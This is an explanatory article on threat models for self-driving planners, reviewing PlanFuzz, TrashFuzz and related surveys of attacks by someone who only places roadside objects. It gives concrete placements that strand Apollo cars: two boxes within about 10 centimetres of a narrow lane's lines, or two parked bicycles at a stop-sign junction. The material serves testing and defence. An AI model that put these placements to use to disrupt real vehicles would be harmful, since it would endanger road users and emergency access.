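# Threat models for autonomous driving planners when the attacker knows the code but controls only outside objects

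## How a driving planner works and where an attacker can reach it

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, so that engineers can test a system against it. In one threat model for self-driving cars, the attacker targets the planner, the software that decides when the car cruises, stops or changes lane. The attacker knows how the planner's code works but cannot touch the car, and can only place or move ordinary objects in the street, such as cardboard boxes, bicycles or another vehicle. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) sets out this model and presents PlanFuzz, a tool that searches planner code for faults that such an attacker could exploit.

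### From the roadside to the brakes

Suppose a cardboard box stands beside a road, just outside the lane of an approaching self-driving car. Most driving systems deal with the box in a chain of modules. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this chain as beginning with the sensors. Cameras record images, radar detects obstacles by radio waves, and LiDAR, a laser scanner, returns a cloud of 3D points, a few of which lie on the box. Satellite positioning and motion sensors supply data on the car's position and movement.

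Perception turns these signals into a description of the surroundings. Neural networks usually detect the objects, and the system locates the car by matching LiDAR points against a detailed stored map. This stage produces a list of objects that includes the box, with its size and position. Prediction then estimates where each moving object will go. That estimate can easily be wrong for a pedestrian near a crossing, but there is little to estimate for a box. Planning uses the list to produce a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the car to follow. Control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands.

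Planning usually has three layers. Route planning selects the roads to the destination. The behavioral planner makes the driving decisions along that route, such as whether to cruise, stop, change lane or wait at a junction. Local planning then computes the exact trajectory for each decision. A box at the kerb doesn't affect the route, and local planning only carries out the behavioral planner's decisions. The behavioral planner decides whether to treat the lane as open, and it is the layer that Wan and colleagues tested.

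### Two planners that anyone can read

Much of what outsiders know about planner faults comes from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. The Chinese technology company Baidu has developed Apollo since 2017, and a research group at Nagoya University started Autoware in 2015. Both cover everything from sensing to control, and engineers can install either one on a real vehicle and drive it on public roads.

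The Apollo and Autoware planners are built differently. Apollo divides the work into separate tasks, such as avoiding obstacles or passing an intersection, and selects the tasks that fit the driving situation. The Autoware planner that Wan and colleagues tested was a single finite state machine, a program that changes its behaviour only by moving from one defined state to another. They tested Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0, and both projects have changed considerably since. *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0* (Gopal, 2024) reported on Apollo's tenth version in December 2024, and the Autoware Foundation announced Autoware 2.0 on 2 November 2026. Wan and colleagues tested only open-source systems because they had no access to other code, so their results are not direct evidence about the planner in, for example, a Waymo taxi.

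Current documentation shows what a planner has to work with. According to Autoware's *Planning* and Autoware's *Planning component design*, the main inputs are:

- a map with the shapes and connections of the lanes and the traffic rules that apply to them
- the car's own position, speed and acceleration
- a list of objects that the map does not contain, such as vehicles and pedestrians
- the state of the traffic lights
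- the destination and a speed limit that the operator sets

Autoware's record of an object includes its type, shape, dimensions, position, motion, predicted paths and the probability that it exists. Autoware also gives the planner a set of obstacle points, without shape or speed, for emergency stops. A physical box can therefore appear in the planner's input both as an object and as obstacle points. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* lists similar inputs under four headings: routing, perception and prediction, vehicle status and localization, and the map.

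None of these inputs records why an object is where it is. A box that fell off a lorry produces the same entry as one that somebody carefully placed there. An attacker who can put objects in the street can therefore add entries to the planner's input without access to the car, as long as perception works properly.

Wan and colleagues showed a consequence of this in the Apollo 5.0 code that measures the free width of a lane. The code starts from the two lane boundaries. For each stationary obstacle, it adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer to the side facing the lane, and if the buffer reaches into the lane, it moves the boundary inwards. If the remaining width is less than the car's width, 2.11 metres by default, the code marks the lane as blocked.

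Take a lane 2.7 metres wide, which Wan and colleagues give as the minimum in urban areas. One box right against the outside of the line leaves 2.3 metres, and the car drives on. A second box against the opposite line changes the result:

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres

That is less than 2.11, so on a single-lane road the car stops and stays there, even though its lane is empty. Perception has reported both boxes correctly, and the program has run as written. The fault is in the buffer, which is the same size wherever the obstacle stands. By the same calculation, two such boxes leave the car enough room in a lane wider than about 2.9 metres, so the fault is limited to narrower lanes.

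### Programmed and learned planners

The width check is an example of programmed logic. Engineers wrote the rule by hand, and a tester can point to the line of code that marks the lane as "blocked". A learned planner has no such line because it is a neural network that engineers have trained, often on records of human driving, to produce a trajectory.

By 2022, the division between learned and programmed planners was already less clear than Wan and colleagues suggested that year. They described learned planners as experimental and wrote that industry-grade systems generally used programmed logic. But Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a planner in which a single network generated the trajectory, with a thin layer of rules on top to guarantee certain behaviours, such as stopping a minimum distance from a red light.

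Autoware now offers both kinds of planner. According to its *Architecture 2.0*, the user chooses at launch between the rule-based planner, which remains the default, and a learned one called the Diffusion Planner. Only one runs at a time, and a separate module validates the trajectory from either. The Diffusion Planner still takes a map, a route, traffic-light states and a list of tracked objects as input, so the box reaches it in much the same form.

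A third design, the end-to-end network, uses one model to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. In this design, the box never becomes an entry in a list that a tester could inspect or edit. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* explains that hand-written systems cope badly with unforeseen situations and with negotiated moves such as merging, while a single large network is difficult to debug and validate. The objects-only threat model developed around programmed planners, and its testing methods rely on the planner being programmed.

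### Goal, knowledge and capability

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks on and defences for the AI components of driving systems, sorts the attacks by these attributes.

The attacker goals in the survey include causing a collision, making the car break a traffic rule, stranding it on the road, and learning private facts such as where a passenger has been. Shen and colleagues classify the attacker's knowledge on the standard scale, where a white-box attacker knows the system's full design and implementation, a grey-box attacker lacks part of that knowledge, and a black-box attacker has no access to the internals.

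An attacker's capability depends mostly on whether they can act in the outside world, at the sensors, or in the internal software. An attacker in the outside world changes the scene itself, for instance by putting a real box at the kerb. An attacker at the sensors feeds in false measurements. Laser light can add points to a LiDAR scan so that an obstacle appears where the road is empty, and fake satellite signals can shift the car's estimate of its own position. In the internal software, malicious code can read or rewrite the messages that pass between modules, or tampering with training data can plant a hidden trigger in a neural network. Attacks on the sensors or software give the attacker freer control over what the planner receives, but they are harder because they require spoofing equipment, or access to the system's internals or its supply chain.

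Shen and colleagues' category of outside-world attacks includes both placing objects and changing an object's surface, such as printing a pattern on a stop sign so that a detector misses the sign. Surface changes were the most common method in their survey, making up half of all the attacks. They work by making perception fail, whereas the two boxes beside the Apollo lane work even though perception succeeds. If a threat model permits "physical objects" without specifying which of these is allowed, the results will mix planner faults with perception faults, and developers will not know which module to repair.

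More than 86 per cent of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed concerned perception, and none concerned prediction or planning. PlanFuzz appeared in the same year as the survey and addressed planning.

### Semantic denial of service

Wan and colleagues give their attacker one goal, which they call semantic denial of service. The attacker makes the planner replace a normal driving decision with an overly cautious one, so that the trip fails or is badly disrupted. Either the car makes an emergency or permanent stop, or it gives up a manoeuvre that the trip depends on, such as a turn or a lane change on its route.

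The word "semantic" distinguishes this failure from those that software testers usually look for. General-purpose tools can detect crashes, hangs and memory corruption regardless of what a program is for. A planner under semantic denial of service keeps running and returns a well-formed decision on time, so recognizing that the decision is wrong requires knowing how cars should drive.

For the same reason, the name can mislead people who classify attacks by the usual security properties. Denial of service normally counts as an attack on availability, but Shen and colleagues define a driving component's availability as its capability to deliver timely and reliable outputs. They classify attacks that change a component's output and so leave the car stuck as attacks on integrity, and label them "mobility degradation". A team that uses both vocabularies should decide which one its report follows.

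A collision is the opposite error, in which the car was not cautious enough. It is much easier to test for than a needless stop, because the test fails whenever the car touches another object in the simulator. A stop may be correct. If an attacker puts a box in the middle of the lane, the car should stop, and the attacker has blocked the road without exposing any fault in the planner. The tester therefore needs a rule for when the car should have carried on. PlanFuzz provides this with planning invariants, which state the conditions on surrounding objects under which the planner must keep to its intended manoeuvre.

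A needless stop can cause harm. Wan and colleagues give the examples of emergency braking on a motorway exit ramp and a stationary car that forces other drivers into the oncoming lane or blocks the road outside a fire station.

Wan and colleagues concentrate on excess caution because they hypothesize that companies will tune their planners to stop when in doubt, since one fatal crash can bring lawsuits and end a business. As evidence, they cite a video in which traffic cones that did not block the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. They suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but they had no official account of the cause. The case is good evidence that unnecessary stops occur in commercial service, but weaker evidence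 about which module causes them, and it involved no attacker.

Roadside rubbish could stop a car with the Apollo fault just as well as two boxes placed on purpose, so every fault of this kind is also an ordinary reliability problem. An attacker, however, can choose the time and place and repeat the attack. Wan and colleagues therefore test only things that a person can easily bring or move, and leave out the weather and the position of buildings.

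### The model of Wan and colleagues

*Too Afraid to Drive* assumes an attacker who wants to cause semantic denial of service using only common physical objects outside the car, such as dumped boxes, bicycles at the roadside, vehicles on the roadway and pedestrians on the pavement. These objects follow basic traffic law and driving norms, so they can pass for harmless. The attacker sends no data directly to the planner and tampers with nothing inside the car. Wan and colleagues assume white-box access to the planner's implementation because PlanFuzz is a tool for developers, who have the source code. They also describe a stronger threat model, in which the attacker spoofs the sensors or compromises internal components. They expect that this model might expose more faults, but that the equipment and inside access it requires could make the attacks less realistic, and they leave its systematic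 study to future work.

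## Deciding what the attacker knows

PlanFuzz assumes that the tester has white-box access. Wan and colleagues made this assumption with developers in mind, and they do not claim that a real attacker needs the code. The tester needs the code to find a fault, but an attacker may be able to trigger that fault just by putting a box in the right place.

A fault in Apollo shows how an attacker can learn from the code what experiments might miss. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to leave. The code counts a bicycle as queuing in a lane if it is within 5 metres of that lane, so a bicycle parked on the pavement can join the list and never leave it. A timeout lets the car go if only one vehicle or bicycle remains, but with two parked bicycles the timeout never applies and the car waits indefinitely. Somebody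 experimenting in the street with one bicycle would see the car pause and then drive off, and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Somebody reading the code can see that a second bicycle changes the outcome, and can easily explain the attack to others, who then need only two bicycles to carry it out.

Even for a tester, part of the benefit of knowing the code is speed. PlanFuzz found nine faults in Apollo and Autoware. When Wan and colleagues switched off its code-based guidance and placed objects at random within the same rules, they still found all nine, but took about 4.5 times as long on average. They were still running the real planner, and they started from driving situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. An attacker who obtained a working copy of a planner without its source might still find many of its faults.

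Researchers elsewhere in software security also distinguish what the tool can access from what the attacker can access. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 static analysers, programs that look for security flaws in code without running it. Only 28 of the surveyed papers describe an attacker. Of these, twelve assume that the attacker knows nothing about the software's internals, seven assume some knowledge, and five assume full access to the source code.

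### What the tester has and what the attacker has

The term "white-box" does not specify what an attacker knows about a particular car on a particular day. Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the planner's implementation and cannot tamper with anything inside the car, but they do not discuss the other items. The table gives the reading that follows from those two assumptions.

| Item | Tester using PlanFuzz | Attacker at the roadside |
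|---|---|---|
| Planner source code | Yes | Granted |
| Parameter values | Yes | Granted for values in the code, but not for an operator's own settings |
| Software version | Yes | Implied, since the code must match the car |
| Map | Yes, with the recorded inputs | Not specified, but anyone can measure a lane |
| Planned route | Yes, from the recorded drive | Not granted |
| Live detections | Yes, and can add to them | Not granted |
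| Internal variables | Yes, saved and restored | Not granted |

Exact parameter values matter more for some faults than for others. By the earlier lane-width calculation, Apollo 5.0 treats a 2.7-metre lane as blocked only if the two boxes stand, on average, within about 10 centimetres of the lines. Autoware's buffer is 1.2 metres, three times Apollo's, so each box can stand more than 80 centimetres from the line of a lane that wide. An attacker who had never seen the Autoware code could misjudge the distance by half a metre and still stop the car.

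An attacker may not need the exact software version that the car runs. Wan and colleagues describe the planners in Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 as significantly different in design, but all seven of the Apollo faults appear in both, and they confirmed that the faults were still present in 6.0. Across those releases, an attacker could have used an old copy of the code against a newer car.

Other threat models give the attacker some of the remaining items without any access to the car. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assumes an attacker who has a map of the car's likely route but no live contact with the car. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) expects the car to drive to a public place that the attacker controls, so the attacker does not need to know the rest of its route. *Beyond Crash*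 (2026) assumes that the attacker can infer the likely driving software from the car's make, model and public information. This attacker drives in front of the car with a camera and LiDAR, and can measure the car's position but not what the car has detected.

### Recorded drives and saved variables

PlanFuzz uses much more information than the code provides. Wan and colleagues recorded 40 drives in a simulator, each up to 47 seconds long, and used the planner's input at each decision as a separate starting point. Before each test, the tool restores a saved copy of the planner's internal variables so that the planner behaves as if it were still in that drive. The tool then writes the attacker's objects directly into the input, with their true sizes and positions. A person at the roadside can see the car's speed and position but cannot read the planner's other inputs or its internal variables.

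This gap hardly matters for boxes and parked bicycles. A box stays where it is while the car approaches, so the attacker does not need to know the car's speed or the contents of its variables at any moment. Apollo made roughly nine decisions a second in the recorded drives, and a box at the kerb would be present for all of them. The attacker also has some leeway in placing the boxes along the road, since the two boxes can be up to 5 metres apart in Apollo and only have to fall within the same 35-metre planning range in Autoware.

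Faults that involve moving objects are harder to reproduce on the street. In one Apollo fault, the car brakes for a pedestrian who has already crossed and is walking away from the junction. The planner uses the angle between the pedestrian's walking direction and their position relative to the car to judge whether they are approaching. That angle changes as the car moves, so the attacker would have to pick the moment by eye.

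One Autoware fault occurs only when two vehicles, one in the lane on each side, come within the planner's range at the same time. The planner compares their predicted paths with the paths it is considering. PlanFuzz writes those predictions into the input, but on the road the car's own prediction software produces them, and the attacker cannot see them.

An attacker can trigger some moving-object faults without knowing as much hidden information. Apollo can give up a lane change because another vehicle is following closely in the same lane, and the driver of that vehicle can see the gap. The driver doesn't know the route, so can't tell when the car will need to change lane, but can keep following it until it does.

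PlanFuzz outputs examples of placements that trigger a fault, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these do not show the full range of placements that would. A tester can find that range for a box with a few more trials. For a moving object, the tester should also vary the timing and the car's speed, and report the range over which the fault still occurs. A fault that requires a pedestrian to turn within the same tenth of a second every time would be of little use to an attacker on the pavement.

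### One label for different attackers

Published figures on attacker knowledge are hard to compare because researchers apply the labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to different parts of the car. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues classed 66.7 per cent of attacks as white-box, 24.1 per cent as grey-box and 9.3 per cent as black-box, which corresponds to 36, 13 and 5 of the 54 attacks they list. Most of the grey-box and black-box work had appeared in the previous two years, and Shen and colleagues welcomed it as more practical.

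Those figures are out of date, and they never covered planners. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a more recent survey, lists both white-box and black-box attacks on trajectory planning. Its white-box attacks use the internals of a learned model, and knowing those is different from reading a programmed rule.

An attacker who knows the planner but not the perception networks is grey-box by Shen and colleagues' definitions. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses "gray-box" for much the same knowledge. Its attacker knows the whole state machine that makes the decisions but has only limited knowledge of the learned models. In one example, the attacker wants to push a self-driving car into the state "Stopped".

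*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) assumes the reverse. Its attacker has white-box access to the network that maps the road from sensor data, but no knowledge of the planner. The paper presents the black-box planner as a more realistic assumption. Both attackers know one component well and another poorly, but a tester could not substitute one attacker for the other.

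*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rates knowledge of the neural network separately from knowledge of the whole vehicle system, with two levels for the network and three for the system. When the reviewers sorted 21 papers into categories, they still disagreed most at first about attacker knowledge, partly because papers do not always state it. A test report can avoid much of this ambiguity by stating what the attacker knows about each component, as in "white-box for the planner, black-box for perception".

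### Whether to assume that the attacker has the code

One objection to assuming a white-box attacker is that companies such as Waymo keep their planners secret. Most of the attacks in the taxonomy also require full knowledge of the neural network, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues find such attacks implausible outside the laboratory unless the network leaks or the attacker has a close substitute.

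Their doubt applies less to planner faults than to attacks on neural networks. Attackers of neural networks often use the network's internal values to compute a pattern or shape that fools it, which is hard to do without those values or a good substitute. The Apollo faults depend on a distance or a number of objects, which an attacker could learn from somebody else or perhaps find by trial and error with passing cars. Nearly all of the 21 attacks in the taxonomy worked without inside knowledge of the rest of the vehicle system, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues advise developers not to assume that hiding the system's details makes a car more secure.

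Secrets can also leak. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) lists three ways to gain full knowledge of a perception model: breaking into the system, getting access through an insider, and reconstructing the model from its responses (model extraction). The attacker in that paper has already compromised the car, so the first route fits poorly with an attacker who controls only outside objects. The insider route fits well, because a former employee who remembers one distance threshold needs no further access to the company or the car.

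The general argument for assuming that the attacker knows how a system works comes from cryptography. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key remains secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, gives a similar reason for testing a defence against an attacker who knows its complete policy: the defence should not depend on hiding the algorithm.

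The principle only partly fits a planner. The owner of a cipher can change the key after a leak, but a planner has no key. If its reliability depends on nobody knowing the width of a buffer, the developer's only remedy after a leak is to change the software. This is a good reason to look for faults with access to the code.

Sceptics are right that not every fault found this way is urgent. Repairs can add risk, since a smaller buffer may bring the car closer to real obstacles, and a developer could take on that risk to fix a fault that no outsider would ever discover. It makes sense to search with full knowledge and then rate each fault by what a person must know to trigger it. The stop-sign fault would rank high, because two parked bicycles are enough to trigger it. The Autoware fault, which involves two moving vehicles, would rank lower. *AuthGuard-R* supports a similar split between black-box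 experiments, which measure exposure through ordinary interaction, and white-box experiments, which test whether the defence holds against the strongest attacker.

### What outsiders can inspect in 2026

The secrecy objection is stronger for some cars than for others. Outsiders can read the code of Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai. *Open-Source AV Ecosystem* (2026), an unofficial overview, reports that more than 500 companies in over 20 countries use Autoware, in vehicles that include shuttle buses and robotaxis. Assuming that an attacker has the planner's code is ordinary for those vehicles, although the operator may have changed the settings. Baidu's case is less clear because its own robotaxis may not run the public Apollo code. Waymo has not made its planner's code public.

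In *Nvidia Releases Open-Source Software for Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Reuters reported that the chip company had released a different kind of system, Alpamayo-R1, a model that combines vision, language and driving actions. According to IT Brief UK, the Alpamayo family was previously aimed at research and development. Nvidia says the current licence lets developers use any of the models commercially without asking for further permission. Outsiders can therefore study the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of a model that a company may build into a product.

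The model in the car may differ from the one whose weights are public. Nvidia intends its largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for development work in the cloud, where its outputs help to train other models. Nvidia also describes developers adapting open weights into smaller models that run on the vehicle. An attacker with the public weights would then have a model related to the one in the car, which may or may not be the close substitute described in the taxonomy. An outsider also can't simply look up the width of a safety buffer in the weights.

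### An attacker without the code

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested Apollo under nearly the opposite assumptions. The attacker in its tool, TrashFuzz, knows nothing about Apollo's code or design but can see the perception software's output and chassis data. The attacker may only move or modify ordinary roadside objects, such as bins, benches and trees, following public guidelines for placing them.

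TrashFuzz starts with a random arrangement of objects and runs the car past it in a simulator. It uses the recorded drive to calculate how close the car came to breaking each traffic law. It then alters each object in turn, runs the new arrangements, and bases the next round on the change that made the most difference. Sun and colleagues allowed 620 simulated drives per search when they compared TrashFuzz with an earlier tool.

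Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of the 24 testable traffic laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed. Some arrangements produced aggressive driving instead, and in one, a few bins caused Apollo to misidentify a red light as green.

Sun and colleagues identified 82 separate ways to break the laws. With seven added objects, TrashFuzz found about 20 of these per search on average, but Apollo committed 7 of them with no added objects. Apollo may therefore break some of the 15 laws even without added objects.

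TrashFuzz is good evidence that a search can succeed without the code, but weaker evidence that a stranger in the street could do the same, because a stranger has no feed of the car's detections and cannot repeat the same drive hundreds of times. That attacker would need a copy of the whole system to practise on. Anyone can get a copy of Apollo, but an attacker targeting a closed commercial car would have to work from its visible behaviour.

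Sun and colleagues traced the failures they found to perception, whereas PlanFuzz gives the planner correct information about every object. Apollo sometimes took bins for pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them to move. In other cases the added objects overloaded the software that recognises traffic lights, and the car stopped for a red light that wasn't there. To someone watching from the pavement, both failures look like the work of an overly cautious planner. A developer who saw only a car waiting beside some bins might loosen the planner's rules about pedestrians instead of fixing the object detector.

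## Deciding what the attacker may place and what counts as a planner fault

Any car should stop for a box in the middle of its lane, so a test that allowed one there would fail even a faultless planner. Wan and colleagues therefore restrict the attacker to objects that should not change the car's decision. If the car stops for one of these objects, that is evidence of a planner fault.

Sun and colleagues, whose TrashFuzz tool follows official placement rules, also rule out a bin in the middle of the road, but their reason is that it would look unnatural. The two reasons can lead to different limits. A lorry unloading legally in a narrow street looks natural but may leave no room to pass. The car is right to stop for it, so a planner test has to exclude it.

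### The permitted objects

PlanFuzz adds pedestrians, vehicles, parked bicycles and static objects such as boxes. It keeps each object within 80 metres of the car in both map directions, which Wan and colleagues describe as a common perception range. The other limits depend on the type of object.

| Object | Size (length × width × height) | Speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static object | 0.5 to 2 m in each dimension | 0 | Any |
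| Parked bicycle | 1.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 m | 0 | Any |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.8 m | Up to 1.4 m/s | Parallel to the road, or straight away from it |
| Vehicle | 4.70 × 2.06 × 2.05 m | Same as the tested car | Along the road |

A speed of 1.4 metres per second is a normal walking pace. The limit on vehicles is stricter than it looks because an added vehicle always travels at the tested car's speed, so PlanFuzz never tests a very slow vehicle in the next lane. The limit on boxes is looser, since few people could carry a box 2 metres on every side. The size doesn't matter for the Apollo lane fault, which depends only on where each box's inner edge is.

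PlanFuzz leaves the tested car's speed as it was in the recorded drive, because Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control it.

Some objects are borderline. Apollo treats an unknown moving object as a pedestrian, and Wan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use several rovers (small wheeled robots) in place of people. Rovers are outside the car, but they are uncommon on most pavements. A threat model should state whether it allows them, because they let one person do what would otherwise take a group.

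### What a planning invariant contains

Wan and colleagues use planning invariants to decide whether the car should have carried on, because limits on size and speed aren't enough to determine that. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour the planner must keep to while those conditions hold. In the Apollo lane example, the situation is following a single lane, the condition is that all objects are static and outside the lane, and the required behaviour is to keep driving.

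The logic behind this example is a single conditional, in which the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

IsSafeToDrive → ¬Stop

A program can easily detect a stop, but the left-hand side is harder to check because no variable in the planner records whether it was safe to drive. A planning invariant replaces "safe to drive" with conditions that a program can calculate from the objects' positions, speeds and paths. Wan and colleagues derived these conditions from common driving norms, such as a driver's handbook rule against blocking normal traffic, and tried to choose them conservatively.

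If any object breaks a condition, the invariant does not apply. The planner may be right or wrong to stop in that case, but PlanFuzz does not count the stop as a fault.

Wan and colleagues wrote invariants for eight driving situations:

- following the lane on a single-lane road
- following the lane on a road with several lanes
- changing lane
- borrowing the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle
- crossing a junction with stop signs
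- crossing a junction with traffic lights
- crossing a junction with neither
- parking in an empty bay

The conditions are much the same in most of these situations. Static objects and pedestrians must be off the road, and vehicles must be following the car or using lanes it doesn't need. Lane borrowing and parking have extra conditions. For example, when the car is borrowing a lane, the attacker may also place something in the blocked lane, beyond the obstacle the car needs to pass.

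### The conditions in symbols

The formulas use positions relative to the road instead of map coordinates. For any point p, let l(p) be its sideways distance from the centre of the nearest lane, and let h be half the width of that lane. Let s be a vehicle's position along the lane and v its speed.

The condition for a static object x is:

StaticOffRoad(x): |l(p)| > h for every corner p of x

In words, every corner of the object lies outside the lane. The condition for a moving pedestrian covers the whole predicted path and adds a test of direction:

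DynamicOffRoad(x): |l(p)| > h for every corner p at every point on x's path, and heading(x) · towardsLane < 0

The dot stands for the inner product of two directions, which is negative when they point more than 90 degrees apart. The pedestrian must therefore stay off the road and walk away from it.

A vehicle can meet either of two conditions. The first applies to a vehicle behind the tested car:

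FollowVehicle(x): lane(x) = lane(car), s(x) + g < s(car), v(x) ≤ v(car), and x stays in its lane

Here g is a safe following distance. The vehicle must be in the same lane, at least that far behind, and no faster than the car. The second condition covers traffic in other lanes:

IrrelevantVehicle(x): lane(x) ≠ lane(car), and x stays in its lane

When the car wants to borrow a lane, the vehicle must also keep out of the lane that the car is about to enter.

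For lane following, Wan and colleagues combine the conditions into one property. O is the set of surrounding objects, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or":

For every x in O:
(x is static → StaticOffRoad(x))
∧ (x is a vehicle → FollowVehicle(x) ∨ IrrelevantVehicle(x))
∧ (x is a pedestrian → DynamicOffRoad(x) ∨ StaticOffRoad(x))

If all of this holds, then ¬Stop.

A vehicle stopped in the lane ahead meets neither vehicle condition, so the property does not require the car to keep going. It also does not require the car to keep going if one pedestrian steps into the road, even if every other object is harmless.

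Anyone who implements the formulas should compare them with the ranges in the table. PlanFuzz allows pedestrians to walk parallel to the road, which makes their inner product exactly zero, but DynamicOffRoad requires a number below zero. Taken literally, the formula excludes the most ordinary case, a pedestrian walking along the pavement. Wan and colleagues say in words only that the pedestrian must show no intention of moving towards the lane, so "≤ 0" would match their description better.

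### The blocked lane in Apollo 5.0

The width check in Apollo 5.0, with its 0.4-metre buffer and 2.11-metre minimum width, shows how a planner can break this property. A short derivation gives every combination of lane width and box position that causes the fault.

Measure sideways from the centre of the lane, with positions on the left negative. If the lane is w metres wide, its left edge is at −w/2. A box standing d metres outside that edge has its inner side at −w/2 − d. Apollo moves that side 0.4 metres towards the lane, then takes whichever is further right, the result or the lane edge:

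left limit = max(−w/2, −w/2 − d + 0.4) = −w/2 + max(0, 0.4 − d)

With a second box at the same distance outside the right edge, the right limit is w/2 − max(0, 0.4 − d). Subtracting one limit from the other gives the width that Apollo considers free:

free width = w − 2 max(0, 0.4 − d)

When boxes touch the edges of a 2.7-metre lane from outside, d = 0 and the formula gives 1.9 metres, so the car stops. If the boxes are moved outwards by any tiny amount, they satisfy StaticOffRoad, and the stop then breaks the invariant.

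By the same formula, with d = 0, Apollo blocks the lane only if w − 0.8 < 2.11, so the fault disappears when the lane is at least 2.91 metres wide. In the 2.7-metre lane, the condition is 2.7 − 2(0.4 − d) < 2.11, which gives d < 0.105, so boxes more than about 10 centimetres outside the lines have no effect. In a 2.8-metre lane, the limit is about 5 centimetres.

If the boxes stand at different distances, the widths they take from the lane add up. Together they must take more than 0.59 metres to block a 2.7-metre lane. One box can take at most 0.4 metres, so a single box outside the lane never causes the fault. If one box touches its line, the other can be up to 0.21 metres from the opposite line and still block the lane.

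These limits depend on the car's width. Wan and colleagues give widths of 2.11 to 2.14 metres, including mirrors, for car models that developers often use. If the code used a width of 2.14 metres, the fault would persist in lanes up to 2.94 metres wide.

The choice of recorded drives matters just as much. Wan and colleagues recorded three drives on straight single-lane roads, with lanes 2.7, 3.0 and 3.5 metres wide. By the formula, only the drive in the narrowest lane could expose the fault. A team that had recorded only the other two could have run PlanFuzz for weeks without finding it.

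### How much room the car should need

A car in the centre of the 2.7-metre lane would pass each box with about 30 centimetres to spare. People could disagree about whether that is enough. StaticOffRoad has no minimum clearance, so PlanFuzz counts the stop as a fault even if the boxes are only a millimetre outside the lines.

*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard. It tests whether Apollo abandons a good route after somebody adds traffic cones or vehicles that leave the route free, and it treats more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle as a safe passing distance. By that standard, Apollo's stop would never be a fault, because Apollo blocks the lane only when the gap between the boxes, w + 2d, is less than 2.91 metres, which would leave a centred car less than 0.4 metres on each side.

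The stop is still hard to defend, mainly because it is permanent. A careful human driver might slow to walking pace between the boxes, or even pause to look, but would not wait there indefinitely. Apollo also accepts the same 30 centimetres between the car and the lane line when no boxes are present. The case for a fault would be much weaker if the car had only slowed down.

Autoware has a similar fault. Its larger buffer can stop the car when there is more than a metre to spare on each side. Both standards would count that as a fault, so it does not depend on this argument.

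The clearance rule can count sensible stops as faults if it is too broad, or miss real faults if it is too narrow. Suppose the tester counted any stop as a fault if the gap was wider than the car. Two boxes could then reach 20 centimetres into the 2.7-metre lane from each side, leaving 2.3 metres for a car 2.11 metres wide. Stopping would be sensible with less than 10 centimetres on each side, but the tester would call it a fault. As an example of a rule that is too narrow, Sun and colleagues keep fixed objects more than 10 metres from a single-lane road, which would rule out every placement that triggers the Apollo fault.

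Wan and colleagues checked each fault by hand and report that PlanFuzz produced no false positives, meaning that every reported stop or abandoned manoeuvre broke one of their invariants. A driver or regulator might still reject those invariants, some of which are more debatable than the rule for boxes.

### A pedestrian beside a crosswalk

In one such case, a pedestrian stands off the road near a crosswalk at traffic lights. If the distance between the pedestrian and the car's intended path is below a threshold, Apollo stops the car before the crosswalk and keeps it there for as long as the pedestrian stays. Wan and colleagues count this as a fault because the pedestrian is off the road and standing still.

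A driver might well disagree. People usually stand at the edge of the road before they cross, and where, under local rules, drivers should give way to people waiting to cross, stopping is the correct first response. The formula also omits part of the condition Wan and colleagues give in words, which is that the pedestrian is off the road and shows no intention of moving towards the car or its lane. For a standing pedestrian, StaticOffRoad checks only position, as it does for a box. A person who faces the road and is about to step out therefore satisfies the formula, just like one who is reading a phone with their back to the traffic.

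The traffic lights also matter. If the car is going straight on green, a pedestrian at that crosswalk normally faces a red signal, but a car turning at the same junction may meet pedestrians who also have a green signal. Wan and colleagues' drives include both movements, but the pedestrian condition does not include the signal.

A better rule would distinguish giving way from refusing to go. It could let the car stop at first but require it to move off, slowly if necessary, once the pedestrian has stood still for a set number of seconds and has no signal to cross. Apollo would still fail because its decision depends on distance, not on how long the pedestrian has been there. A planner that waited five seconds and then crept forward would pass, although the original invariant could class its first stop as a fault.

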